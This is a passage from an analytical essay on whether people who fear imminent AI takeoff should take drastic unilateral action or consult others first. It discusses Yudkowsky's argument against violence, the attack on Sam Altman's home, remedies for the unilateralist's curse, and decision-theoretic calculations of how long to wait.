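Yudkowsky has long doubted that institutions would respond in time, but *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) describes a case in which his advice may have helped. People who were proposing a national ban on new datacenters asked his opinion, and he told them that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a datacenter abroad. They later added a ban on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules. He writes that he is still amazed that his words may have had any effect, and that politicians are sometimes far more sensible than he once believed. A change to one proposal is slight evidence that governments would stop a takeoff, but he got that evidence by talking to people.

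The essay is mainly about violence. Yudkowsky still thinks that superintelligence would kill everyone, and he accepts that a law against building it would ultimately depend on force. He rejects violence by individuals because he thinks it would not prevent the disaster. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, which he runs, the company would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips it would have used. If the researcher who was about to make the next discovery died, someone else would make a different discovery a few months later. In his view, stopping 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of the people.

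This argument works no matter how little time is left. The expected loss from waiting is roughly the risk of losing the chance to act multiplied by what the act would achieve. If the act would achieve nothing, even a 90% risk of losing the chance is no reason to hurry. Yudkowsky compares violence to killing puppies because one's child has cancer, which wouldn't cure the child however sure the parent was of the diagnosis.

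Someone who wants to buy time for a treaty might answer that a few months' delay is worth having. Lifland wants a pause partly for that reason, though he is calling for policy rather than sabotage. But a treaty needs the support of voters and politicians, and Yudkowsky points to statistics suggesting that nonviolent movements achieve their aims more often and that violent ones lose public sympathy. The best-known research on this, Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence, so it is only a rough guide to campaigns for a single law. Even so, an attack could backfire by giving governments an excuse to crack down on protest and to treat AI as a matter of national security, which would make public oversight and international agreement harder.

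The law Yudkowsky wants would gather the specialized chips used for large AIs into a limited number of datacenters under international supervision. If a country defied the ban and diplomacy failed, other states would destroy its datacenter with conventional weapons. He thinks this differs from a lone attack because everyone would know the rule in advance and could avoid the force by obeying it. He cites nuclear weapons as a precedent. People who feared in 1945 that the bomb would spread worked for an international system to limit it instead of attacking the owners of uranium mines. The United States and the Soviet Union both came to support that system.

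That precedent only partly reassures someone who expects takeoff next year, since countries did not begin signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968. But even if a treaty would come too late, that does not mean an attack on one company would help. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against attempts to stop one person, company or building when others can take its place. It does not rule out a leak that gives legislators proof they lacked, or a company's pause that makes an agreement easier to reach. It also does not apply to his own example from 2022, burning all the world's GPUs. That would affect every developer at once, but nobody can do it today.

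### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Yudkowsky's distinction between lawful and individual force matters in practice. On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and set a gate alight. Federal prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man from Texas, alleging that he had travelled to San Francisco to kill the head of an AI company (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), he also tried to break the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the place down.

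In May he pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder, attempted arson and other charges (AP, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the latest account of the case, reports that at a hearing on July 8 the judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19. The defendant's lawyer said that day that his client had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment.

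Goldman links the suspect to a message posted on December 3, 2025, on a public chat server run by Pause AI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of dangerous AI. The message read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Pause AI said he had posted 34 messages over two years, none of which explicitly called for violence. He had also joined the online forum of Stop AI, the group that planned to blockade OpenAI's office, and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says it firmly told him yes, and that he then stopped posting.

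More than four months passed between the "midnight" message and the attack. If prosecutors are right that the defendant carried it out, he had plenty of time to consult people who shared his fears, and at least one group answered him in a single exchange. But the charges are unproven, and if his lawyer is right about the psychosis, the case is weak evidence of how people usually respond to an argument about deadlines.

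It did start a dispute about whether such arguments are themselves dangerous. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long followed both groups, told Goldman that warnings of imminent extinction can radicalize young, anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that campaign for regulation. He warned that ignoring their concerns could breed resentment, as he believes it did with the Luddites, the English textile workers who turned to breaking machines in the nineteenth century. Both could be right, since a true warning can still push a few people towards something useless or harmful.

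Stop AI had already had a similar scare involving one of its co-founders. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices. He had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another leader during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. The group says it removed him that year and has always been nonviolent. Here too, the others disagreed with the man who wanted to go furthest, but the most a group can do is expel a member, which does not stop him from acting alone.

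Most people who worry about AI do not want drastic action. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026), an article on the San Francisco news site Mission Local, describes a gap between the urgency AI safety advocates feel and their openness to drastic measures. Its example of someone who did take such a measure is a 22-year-old on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. A hunger strike is drastic, but the danger falls on the striker, who can stop before the harm becomes permanent. It is still worth checking the decision with others, especially if people who share the striker's aims think the sacrifice will achieve little.

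Yudkowsky's argument explains this gap better than the claim, sometimes made by critics, that advocates do not really believe in the danger. People can believe in it completely and still see that violence would not help. But the curse applies even if nearly all of them see this. If 5,000 people were convinced that takeoff was near, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding to attack someone, the chance of at least one attack would be above 99%. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's current leaders, told Goldman that the attack made nonviolent organizing more important, because organizing gives people "something other than violence to do".

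## Deferring to others without waiting for them

Taking other people's judgment into account doesn't always require a delay, though people who want to act at once and people who want to wait mostly agree that it does. Bostrom and colleagues describe several remedies for the unilateralist's curse, and an actor can apply most of them in an afternoon without contacting anyone. If one of these quick remedies works nearly as well as a real consultation, someone who fears that time to act is running out can use it instead of acting on their own estimate alone or waiting to hear everyone else's.

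### Which remedies take time

Two of the remedies are slow. The people able to act can share everything they know and debate what to do, or they can hold a majority vote and abide by it. Either way, they first have to find each other, which is hard if they don't know who else could act. Sharing information may also be the act in dispute, as when a few scientists know how to make a virus more dangerous. And people often still disagree after hearing the same evidence.

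The other remedies don't require actors to meet when the decision comes. Actors can require a higher estimate of the act's value before they go ahead. They can imagine how those able to act would vote, and follow the result. They can obey laws and customs that discourage acting alone. Or they can leave the decision to one person they agreed on beforehand. The paper's deliberately silly example is a rule that only the tallest person decides. This removes the curse because the tallest person's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

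Suppose again that five people can take the action and that their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The remedies then compare as follows.

| What the five people do | Takes time? | Chance that a harmful act (worth −1) happens | Chance that a good act (worth +1) does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on any estimate above 0 | No | 58% | 0.01% |
| One person, chosen beforehand, decides | No | 16% | 16% |
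| Each acts only on an estimate above 1.13 | No | 8% | 5% |
| They vote | Yes | 3% | 3% |
| They pool all they know | Yes | 1% | 1% |

If the act is equally likely to be good or harmful, raising the bar for acting cuts the chance of a mistake from 29% to under 7%, and pooling everyone's information cuts it to about 1%. Raising the bar therefore achieves about four-fifths of the reduction possible through full consultation, and it can be done immediately. Bostrom and colleagues likewise found that the rules without communication did nearly as well on average as those with it. For someone who has already raised the bar, waiting to consult others removes only the remaining five or six percentage points of risk, though these still matter a great deal if a mistake could be catastrophic.

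### Judging the act as if everyone else had held back

An actor's decision makes a difference only if nobody else acts. The actor should therefore estimate the act's value assuming that everyone else considered it and held back, which is much the same as assuming that their own estimate is the highest. Experienced auction bidders similarly bid less for an oil field than they think it is worth, because they will win only if everyone else thought it was worth less.

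Bostrom and colleagues calculate how far the bar for acting should rise when the true values of possible acts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and each actor's error also has variance 1. If only one person is able to act, that person should go ahead on any estimate above 0. The bar is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. It then rises more slowly, to about 1.13 for five, so a rough count of the people able to act is good enough.

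For example, an engineer might be considering whether to publish alarming test results and estimate the value of publishing at 0.8. Estimates are noisy and most acts do little good, so an engineer who was the only one with the results should halve this and expect a benefit of 0.4, which still favors publishing. If one colleague also has the results and has held back because of an estimate below 0.54, the expected benefit falls to about 0.10, and publishing is still just worthwhile. If three colleagues have the results and all held back because their estimates were below the threshold of 1, the expected benefit is about −0.06, so the engineer should not publish, despite having the same evidence and having spoken to nobody.

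With four people, the higher bar lowers the chance that somebody takes an act worth −1 from 50% to 9%, but it raises the chance that nobody takes an act worth +1 from less than 0.1% to 6%. Someone who finds that 6% too high because they believe failing to act means extinction should include that belief in their estimate of the act's value rather than lower the bar. An act that really would prevent extinction ought to clear a bar of 1 easily.

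The rule also works less well when people can't tell a strong case from a weak one. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* considers people who get only a yes or a no. Suppose fifteen scientists must each decide whether to write up a risky discovery, and each has a private impression that is right 75% of the time. A scientist with a favorable impression might still stay silent, reasoning that the choice matters only if the other fourteen stay silent, and that their silence would be evidence against writing it up. But if they all reason this way, they will stay silent whatever their impressions, so their silence is no evidence about the discovery and the scientist may as well trust the favorable impression.

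Each person can escape this loop by acting on a favorable impression only some of the time, about 15% in this example. If the paper were harmful, the fifteen would then publish it 43% of the time, compared with 99% if each followed their own impression. If it were good, they would fail to publish it 18% of the time. A majority vote would go wrong less than 2% of the time. Talking to each other therefore helps people far more when they have only a hunch than when they can say how strong their case is.

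### When the others follow a different rule

Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that if identical actors who can't communicate all follow the best rule they could share, none of them can improve the result by departing from it. He also noted that they might do even better if they could take on different roles, such as having one of them decide for all. But in practice an actor rarely knows what rule the others are following, or whether they have heard of the curse.

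If the engineer's three colleagues would each publish on any estimate above 0 but haven't, they must all think publishing is harmful. The engineer's bar should then be about 2.5 instead of 1. But the engineer's restraint achieves much less in this case. The chance that one of the four publishes something harmful falls only from 50% to 40%, because any of the other three may still do it. If the colleagues are so afraid of losing their jobs that they would never publish anything, their silence is not evidence and the bar drops back to 0. It also drops to 0 if all four would make exactly the same error, since the others then know nothing that the engineer doesn't.

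So the rule takes no time to apply, but it requires some knowledge of the other people. An engineer who has known the three colleagues for years may have that knowledge, but someone deciding whether to sabotage a data centre has to guess how many strangers have had the same idea and why they haven't acted on it.

There is also some doubt about whether people can reason this way. In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, Esponda and Vespa (2014) ran a voting experiment in which subjects had to work out what it would mean if their own vote were decisive. Depending on how much feedback they got, 50 to 80% failed to act on this correctly, mainly because they had trouble learning from a hypothetical event. However, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* mentions a study of federal auctions in which companies bid quite rationally. But companies can learn from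 bidding repeatedly, and nobody will have that kind of practice with takeoff.

An actor who has been told the threshold doesn't need to derive it, but putting a number on the act's value is harder. Bostrom and colleagues admit that values seldom come in a form that people can compare with a threshold, and there is no numerical scale for the value of a leak, for example. A rough substitute is to ask whether the act would still look good if several equally well-informed people had considered it and said no. If it would only just look good, its estimated value is probably below the threshold.

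### Guessing how a vote would go

Imagining a vote avoids the arithmetic. If the five people in the table could predict a vote perfectly, they would do as well as if they had held one. If each of them assumed the others agreed with them, they would be back at 58%. Bostrom and colleagues think even poor predictions would help somewhat, provided the most enthusiastic people realize they are unusually enthusiastic.

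People in a hurry seem especially likely to miss this. *Perspective taking as egocentric anchoring and adjustment* (2004) describes experiments in which people estimated what others thought by starting from their own view and adjusting. Time pressure made their estimates more self-centred, and rewards for accuracy made them less so.

Trying harder to imagine the other person's view may not help. *Perspective Mistaking*, by Eyal, Steffel and Epley, reports 25 experiments on whether telling people to take someone else's perspective makes them better at judging that person's thoughts and feelings. According to Nautilus, the researchers concluded that the instruction, if anything, slightly lowered accuracy while making people more confident. The paper's subtitle recommends getting other people's perspective instead, which means asking them. The experiments did not test predictions of how colleagues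 would vote on a leak, and a person may know colleagues' views on that quite well. But someone who has time to imagine a vote usually has time to call a voter, and a single honest "no" from someone expected to agree would show that the imagined vote was unreliable.

The actor must also decide who the voters are. Most officials with clearance to read the Pentagon Papers presumably thought it wrong to leak them, so an imagined vote among people able to leak them would have gone against Daniel Ellsberg. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted the papers published. They also mention that some people are unable to act only because they thought the act was a bad idea and never acquired the means, which is another reason to widen the vote. For instance, a vote among the heads of the leading AI companies on whether to race would leave out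 everyone who didn't start a company because they thought the technology was too dangerous.

Outsiders often lack the facts, and telling them may itself leak the secret. In a note to the earlier version of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues propose imagining how outsiders would vote if they knew the secret, which is hard to do. They also consider a country that wants to vote on a geoengineering project but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They see a case for excluding it from the vote, since the other countries give something up by agreeing to be bound.

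Several electorates can reasonably be defended, so an actor can easily pick the one that gives the answer they want. An employee deciding whether to leak can justify leaking by guessing how the public would vote, or justify staying silent by guessing how the legal department would. Choosing the voters before guessing their votes is therefore safer. If the result changes with each plausible choice of voters, the actor has not found a majority to follow and should fall back on the higher bar.

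### What the law already settles

Obeying the law is the quickest form of deference, because other people have already deliberated. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that institutions reduce the curse in many areas without anyone thinking about it. Too much optimism does little harm when somebody else checks the result before it takes effect. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on even if other researchers might not, because later testing exists to catch dangerous drugs.

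The same holds for some actions involving AI. An engineer who takes the test results to a regulator instead of posting them online gives other people a chance to decide that the results are unimportant, or too dangerous to publish.

Armstrong thinks the curse is most serious where such checks are missing, and he names three kinds of area: those with a small chance of an extreme disaster, those with too little regulation, and new technologies. He wrote that future AI, though not the AI of 2016, would fit all three descriptions. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) suggests that this was still largely true in the United States ten years later. It notes that a company could probably have released, legally and without warning, a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of unknown software flaws.

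So the law gives clear guidance on some drastic acts and none on others. It forbids wrecking a competitor's hardware, but in most places it lets a company either race ahead or stop. Its protection for people who leak information is patchy. According to Winter and Bullock, California's law on frontier AI protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks only if their job includes handling such risks. A bill before Congress when they wrote would protect anyone who told an appropriate federal agency about a substantial and specific danger. Deferring to national law moves the curse from individual actors to countries, because the country with the highest opinion of an act is the most likely to allow it.

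Too much deference can also do harm. Bostrom and colleagues say that curing the unilateralist's curse among people who are already too timid is like wearing a new boot on one foot and an old moccasin on the other. They add that a habit of going along with the group would help a cartel of mafia bosses stay together.

### Smaller steps that keep the larger one possible

An actor who is still unsure can sometimes take a smaller step instead of the full action. In 1974, American microbiologists worried about splicing genes from different organisms agreed to pause such research until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, the following February, which produced guidelines for resuming. The pause delayed their work by some months but ruled out no later options. Four kinds of smaller step might work the same way for AI, though some have to begin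 well before the emergency.

A group can agree in advance that if a particular event happens, a particular person will take a particular step, so that nobody needs to deliberate on the day. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) calls the means of holding people to such a promise a commitment device. The device may be a penalty for breaking the promise or a way of removing the other options, and the promise can depend on events or on what others do. Winter and Bullock recommend laws that take effect only when a stated condition is met. Companies can also make conditional promises to pause.

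A written trigger partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint that people explain away every warning sign, because it records beforehand what they would count as a warning. But it is hard to choose a good trigger for a technology that changes so fast. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions. A private group could meet every few months to update its own trigger. It should also agree on what to do if takeoff seems close and the trigger has not occurred, so that the most alarmed member does not decide alone.

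The second kind of step is to divide the act among many institutions. Critch's example in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* is an "immune system" for AI, a far more secure internet with a network of electromagnetic pulse devices that could shut down any machines running a rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed this on the world, but he would call it a pivotal process if some states and companies designed the devices and others installed them, each in its own territory. He thinks the process is safer because the world changes a piece at a time.

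Such a process works somewhat like a vote, since every institution that joins has judged the plan for itself. But if the plan needs all of them, the most reluctant one can block it. The details are also troubling. One commenter doubted that such pulse devices could work without an explosive charge. The commenter also asked whether a system in the United States would fire one into China if it detected a rogue AI there, and how often the system would be wrong. Critch does not claim that humanity will manage the coordination. Most importantly, building something like this would take years, so it helps with a sudden takeoff only if it is finished before takeoff starts.

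Winter and Bullock propose that governments use those years to pursue radical optionality, which means holding off on heavy regulation while spending almost any amount of money on the ability to regulate well later. They want AI companies to report on their most advanced models and government experts to test them. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers, better security against theft and perhaps a reserve corps of specialists for emergencies. They argue that, given what is at stake, even measures with a 95% chance of being useless would be worth paying for. The burden on companies can be small. Winter and Bullock calculate that one abandoned reporting rule would have required about five companies to email the government every few months.

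This would give a worried engineer somewhere to take the test results, and people there who could understand them. It would not help much if takeoff came next month. Winter and Bullock say building such institutions takes years, and that preparation alone may stop being enough once transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. They also leave out wider emergency powers because they fear governments would abuse them, although they accept that the classic disaster scenarios call for quick and decisive action by the executive. Their fear is reasonable, but a government that followed their advice could be well informed about a takeoff lasting a few weeks and still lack the authority to interrupt it.

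The last kind of step is a small trial of the act itself. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that must decide whether to install an AI system now, run a limited pilot or wait for better models. Installing now earns money immediately, but the system may benefit only partly from later improvements. Waiting costs nothing but teaches the company nothing about its own needs. A pilot costs something, but the company can abandon it, and what the staff learn makes a later installation more valuable. The pilot is better than waiting only if that learning is worth more than the pilot costs.

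In one of Tewari's invented examples, installing now is worth 0.016, waiting 0.160 and the pilot 0.726. More uncertainty about future models raises the value of waiting and of the pilot, and doesn't change the value of installing now. But if a system could absorb nearly all later improvements, installing it now would be worth 0.947, more than the pilot. The company might also lose customers by delaying, which the model represents as a fixed penalty. In the first case, the penalty for running a pilot would have to exceed 0.71 for installing now to be the better choice.

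The model leaves out rivals who respond to what the company does, and its author works for a firm that invests in AI. It is about software purchases, so it can't show that a trial is the right choice before takeoff. But it shows that framing a decision as a choice between acting now and waiting often leaves out a better option, and Tewari's advice on designing a pilot also applies here. A trial should produce information that bears on the later decision, and the people running it should decide in advance which results would make them go ahead or give up. The engineer might show the results to one trusted official and see how the official responds. If the official dismisses them after a careful reading, publishing them may achieve little. If the official buries them, the engineer has a stronger reason to publish than before, and can still do so.

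### Acts that cannot be taken in stages

Some acts have no useful smaller version. Someone who burned a tenth of the world's GPUs would mainly warn the owners of the rest. A failed attempt to hack a rival would lead it to improve its security, so a trial run could itself end the opportunity. Asking others about a sabotage plan carries the same risk, since one of them may tell the target. A smaller step is useful for such acts only if it stays secret or the target can do nothing about it.

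A smaller step is also useless if it would finish after the chance to act had passed, or if nothing it could reveal would change the decision. An actor in this position can still require a stronger case for acting and obey the law, because neither takes any time. But acts that people cannot divide into smaller steps or discuss beforehand tend to be ones that others would try to stop if they knew. Many of those others may share the actor's aims, and their likely opposition is a reason to require an even stronger case.

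## How much waiting is worth when the chance to act may end

An actor who has set a higher threshold for acting and obeyed the law may still favor the act. The remaining choice is whether to go ahead or spend time finding out what other people really think. A single decision-maker can calculate which is better, once the value of waiting includes the risk that the chance to act ends in the meantime.

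In an example from Pindyck, a firm can spend $800 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, but next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 on average after paying for the factory. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. The firm should wait if it will still be able to build next year, but it should build now if today is its only chance.

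Most deadlines are less definite than that. If the firm might lose the site to another buyer during the year, waiting is worth $386 times the chance of keeping the site, which is less than $300 if the risk of losing it is more than 22%. The firm can accept a fairly large risk because half the time the price falls and it is better off not having built.

### The break-even closing risk

The same reasoning works for a drastic act. Say that it gains *a* with probability *p* and otherwise loses *b*, both compared with never acting. Acting now is then worth *pa* − (1 − *p*)*b* on average. Waiting reveals whether the act would do good or harm, and the actor goes ahead only if it would do good. But the window closes first with probability *h*, the closing risk, so waiting is worth (1 − *h*)*pa*. The two choices are equally good when the closing risk is

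*h\** = (1 − *p*)*b* / (*pa*).

The threshold *h\** is the harm the actor can expect to avoid by waiting, divided by the gain that waiting puts at risk. The actor should act now if the closing risk is higher than *h\** and wait if it is lower.

When the possible gain and loss are equal, someone who is 60% sure that the act would help should wait unless the risk of losing the chance to act is above 67%. For someone who is 90% sure, the threshold is 11%. Two people can therefore agree about how soon takeoff will come but disagree about whether there is time to consult anyone. The probability that the act would help, *p*, should already be corrected for the unilateralist's curse.

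| Confidence that the act would help | Loss a tenth of the gain | Loss equal to the gain | Loss five times the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.7% | 67% | never act on this estimate |
| 80% | 2.5% | 25% | never act on this estimate |
| 90% | 1.1% | 11% | 56% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 5.1% |

The formula gives a figure above 100% in two of these cases. In both, acting would do more harm than good on average, so the actor should not act even if the chance will be gone in a minute.

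Multiplying both *a* and *b* by a thousand leaves the break-even risk unchanged, because only their ratio matters. High stakes are therefore as good a reason to avoid getting the act wrong as they are to act at once, though people who want to act at once often cite them as a reason not to wait. Suppose someone puts the chance of human extinction at 50% if nobody acts. If the act would lower this to 40% when it works and raise it to 60% when it backfires, the gain and the loss are both ten percentage points, and an actor who is 60% sure should accept a closing risk of up to 67%. If backfiring would raise the chance of extinction only to 51%, the break-even risk is 6.7%. The actor therefore needs to estimate how much worse a failed act could make things, which is a different question from how bad extinction would be.

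The ratio also explains why a pause and a leak can warrant different decisions on the same day. A company that stops training a model can start again. If restarting would undo four-fifths of the harm of a mistaken pause, the break-even risk for someone who is 60% sure falls from 67% to 13%. For a leak, which nobody can take back, it stays at 67%. If there is a 20% risk that the chance to act will end, that person should pause now but wait before leaking, even if both acts would do equal good when they worked.

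Missing the window matters less if there is another way to get part of the same result. If a later law could still achieve half of what the act would have, missing the window loses only half the gain, and *h\** doubles. Someone who was 90% sure could then accept a closing risk of 22% instead of 11%.

People who wait may also fail to act when the time comes, like the donors Yudkowsky noticed who were always going to give next year. In the formula, this failure has the same effect as losing the opportunity. An actor who is 90% sure, and who thinks there is a 12% chance of never getting round to a good act after waiting, should act now even if the opportunity is certain to remain. But they could also have someone else hold them to the decision, and would lose less that way than by giving up the consultation.

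### When the people consulted may be wrong

So far, waiting has revealed the truth. Colleagues can only give an opinion, and the break-even risk falls as their opinion becomes less reliable. Let *q* be the probability that their verdict is right, whether the act is good or bad, and assume that their mistakes are unrelated to the actor's. If the actor follows their verdict, waiting is worth

(1 − *h*)[*pqa* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*b*].

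When the possible gain and loss are equal, the break-even risk is (*q* − *p*)/(*p* + *q* − 1) if *q* is greater than *p*. If *q* is not greater than *p*, the break-even risk is zero, because the actor would go ahead whatever the colleagues said.

| Confidence that the act would help | How often the others are right | Break-even closing risk |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0% |
| 60% | 80% | 50% |
| 60% | 100% | 67% |
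| 90% | 80% | 0% |
| 90% | 95% | 5.9% |
| 90% | 100% | 11% |

A person who is 90% sure and hears "no" from someone who is right 80% of the time should still be 69% sure. The "no" lowers their confidence without changing the decision, so it isn't worth waiting for. This is the strongest support for premise 4 of the argument for acting at once, the claim that waiting will teach the actor nothing decisive. The premise can hold even when other people are usually right, as long as they are less reliable than the actor is confident.

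But an actor can ask several people. Suppose five colleagues are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Someone who is 90% sure an act is good should go ahead if three of them object but hold back if four or five do. At least four would object to a harmful act 74% of the time, and to a good act less than 1% of the time. Asking all five is worthwhile if the risk of losing the chance to act in the meantime is no more than 7.8%, whereas asking only one isn't worth any such risk. If all five make the same mistakes, asking them all is no better than asking one.

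Less reliable advice is also worth having when the act could do more harm than good. If the possible loss is three times the gain, one colleague who is right 80% of the time can change the mind of someone who is 90% sure. Waiting for that colleague's advice is worthwhile if the risk of losing the chance to act in the meantime is below about 9%. People considering acts that could go very badly wrong therefore have the most reason to consult others, however confident they feel.

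Suppose that consulting others for a week carries a 10% risk of losing the opportunity to act, and that acting would gain as much if it is right as it would lose if it is wrong. If the others' verdict is certain to be correct, an actor should consult them when less than 91% sure that acting is right. That threshold falls to 87% if the others are correct 95% of the time, and to about 75% if they are correct 80% of the time.

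### From a takeoff date to a closing risk

People usually state their beliefs about takeoff as a date, so they first have to convert that date into a closing risk. The simplest way is to assume that takeoff is equally likely to start in any week, given that it hasn't started already, and that the window closes when it does. If a person's median date, which they think takeoff is as likely to come before as after, is a time *T* away, the closing risk of waiting for a time *t* is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*T*).

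| Time spent waiting | Median three years away | Median one year away | Median three months away |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.06% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Two weeks | 0.9% | 2.6% | 10% |
| Three months | 6% | 16% | 50% |
| One year | 21% | 50% | 94% |

Even a person whose median date for takeoff is three months away runs only a 10% risk of losing the chance to act by consulting others for two weeks. If the consultation would settle whether the act would help, and the possible gain and loss are equal, consulting is barely worthwhile for someone who is already 90% sure that it would. Someone who is 60% sure should consult unless their median date is less than nine days away. If the others are right only 95% of the time, the person who is 90% sure should act without consulting when their median date is less than about five months away.

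These figures are based on the assumption that the chance to act lasts until takeoff, but it may end earlier or later. An engineer may lose access to the test results next Friday, long before takeoff, while a government might still be able to shut down datacenters some weeks after takeoff began. The actor should use the date when the particular act stops being possible or useful.

Even if one round of consultation is worthwhile, the next may not be. Someone whose median estimate for the window closing is one year, and who keeps postponing the decision by two weeks, has an even chance of having missed the window after 26 postponements. Good advice also quickly reduces the value of seeking more. If the actor was 90% sure that acting was right, and people who are right 95% of the time approve, the actor should now be 99.4% sure. Even a further consultation that was certain to give the right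 answer would then justify only a 0.6% risk of the window closing, so another two weeks would be too long even with a median of three years. If they disapprove, the actor should be only 32% sure, and should not act unless something changes.

### How long to consult

An actor who is 80% sure that an act would help, and who would gain 1 if it did and lose 1 if it didn't, can choose how long to consult others first. A day of phone calls would produce a verdict that is right 85% of the time, two weeks of discussion would raise this to 95%, and three months of study would settle the matter. These invented rates illustrate how the best length of consultation changes as takeoff gets closer.

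| Median takeoff | Act now | Consult for a day | Consult for two weeks | Study for three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years away | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.74 | **0.76** |
| Three months away | 0.60 | 0.65 | **0.67** | 0.40 |
| One month away | 0.60 | **0.64** | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| One week away | **0.60** | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

The nearer takeoff is, the less time the actor should spend consulting others, but the actor should skip consultation entirely only when almost no time is left. Someone who has ruled out three months of study because takeoff may come within a month has no reason yet to rule out a day of phone calls.

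Doctors face the same choice when a patient is deteriorating. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991) describes Protos, an experimental program that decided how long to keep calculating before recommending a treatment. It compared the benefit of a more exact diagnosis with the harm of delay. In one case, a patient might have had a life-threatening breathing problem that called for dangerous ventilation therapy, or a minor reaction that would probably clear up with little treatment. The program stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against the dangerous treatment, and a complete calculation later gave the same answer. When Horvitz and Rutledge made the delay less harmful, the program continued for 40 seconds and proved that withholding the treatment was the better choice.

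In that case, the lack of time was a reason to stop calculating, but not to choose the drastic treatment. The treatment was dangerous and would have done less good with each passing second, even for a patient who needed it, so the program required a higher probability of serious illness before recommending it. A drastic act over AI may also become less useful as takeoff approaches, and lowering the standard of evidence because time is running out would then be a mistake. An act that could gain 100 or lose 100 is worth taking if its probability of success is above 50%. If the possible gain shrinks to 50 and the possible loss stays the same, that probability must be above 67%.

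### Deadlines that do not arrive at a constant rate

Horvitz and Seiver (1997), in *Time-Critical Action*, distinguish urgency, where each moment of delay does some harm, from a deadline, where delay does little or no harm until a certain moment and a great deal afterwards. If the deadline is uncertain, the decision-maker knows only the probabilities of when it will fall. Their paper applies these ideas to moving injured people to hospital, where the best use of an ambulance depends on how fast each patient is deteriorating.

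So far, the only risk of waiting has been that the window might close, but delay can also reduce the act's gain while the window stays open. If two weeks of waiting reduced the possible gain by 3% in this way, the break-even closing risk for someone who is 90% sure would fall from 11% to about 8%. For someone who is 60% sure, it would fall by only about one percentage point, because that person has much more to gain from learning the truth.

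The assumption of a constant closing rate fails when the closing date is known. Suppose a company will release a model on June 30 and the act is useful only before then. A two-week consultation carries no closing risk if it starts in April, but would end too late if it started on June 20. The actor should learn as much as possible and act at the last moment that still leaves enough time, with some allowance for things going wrong.

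Someone who says "takeoff is a year away" has to say how sure they are of the date before anyone can tell whether they have time to wait. Suppose their estimates form a bell curve centred one year from now, with a standard deviation of one month. The risk that takeoff ends their chance to act within the next two weeks is practically zero, whereas a constant rate with the same median would put it at 2.6%. If eleven and a half months pass without takeoff, the risk for the following two weeks is about 25%.

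In *On Risk and Time Pressure*, Carnehl and Schneider (2022) study a known deadline in more detail. Their example is an entrepreneur who must reach a goal before the money runs out. The entrepreneur can either work on a risky first idea ("doing") or look for a better one ("thinking"). A better idea takes time to carry out, so it is worth less if it comes late. If effort is no burden, the entrepreneur should think first and go back to the original idea only when too little time remains to use a new one. If effort is a burden, an optimistic entrepreneur with plenty of time may try the first idea straight away, stop to think when it does not work, and return to the first idea near the end.

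A tighter deadline can make the entrepreneur start thinking earlier. An entrepreneur with plenty of time may be tempted to test the first idea before looking for alternatives, but when time is short, a new idea is useful only if it comes soon. Time pressure therefore does not always favor action over thought, contrary to a common assumption. The model applies only partly to drastic acts, because it assumes that a failed attempt wastes some of the entrepreneur's effort but does no lasting damage. Trying the first idea to see what happens is a much worse plan when the act cannot be undone.

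People may also be unsure when the danger began. Horvitz and Seiver point out that a doctor or engineer may discover a fault without knowing how long it has been getting worse, which matters when the harm speeds up over time. Similarly, AI companies keep some of their strongest models private, so takeoff could already be under way, and part of the window for acting gone, before an outsider starts a two-week consultation. But if the act no longer works after takeoff begins, the chance that it has already begun also lowers the value of acting today, and may be a reason to check with somebody inside a company first.

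### When news arrives a little at a time

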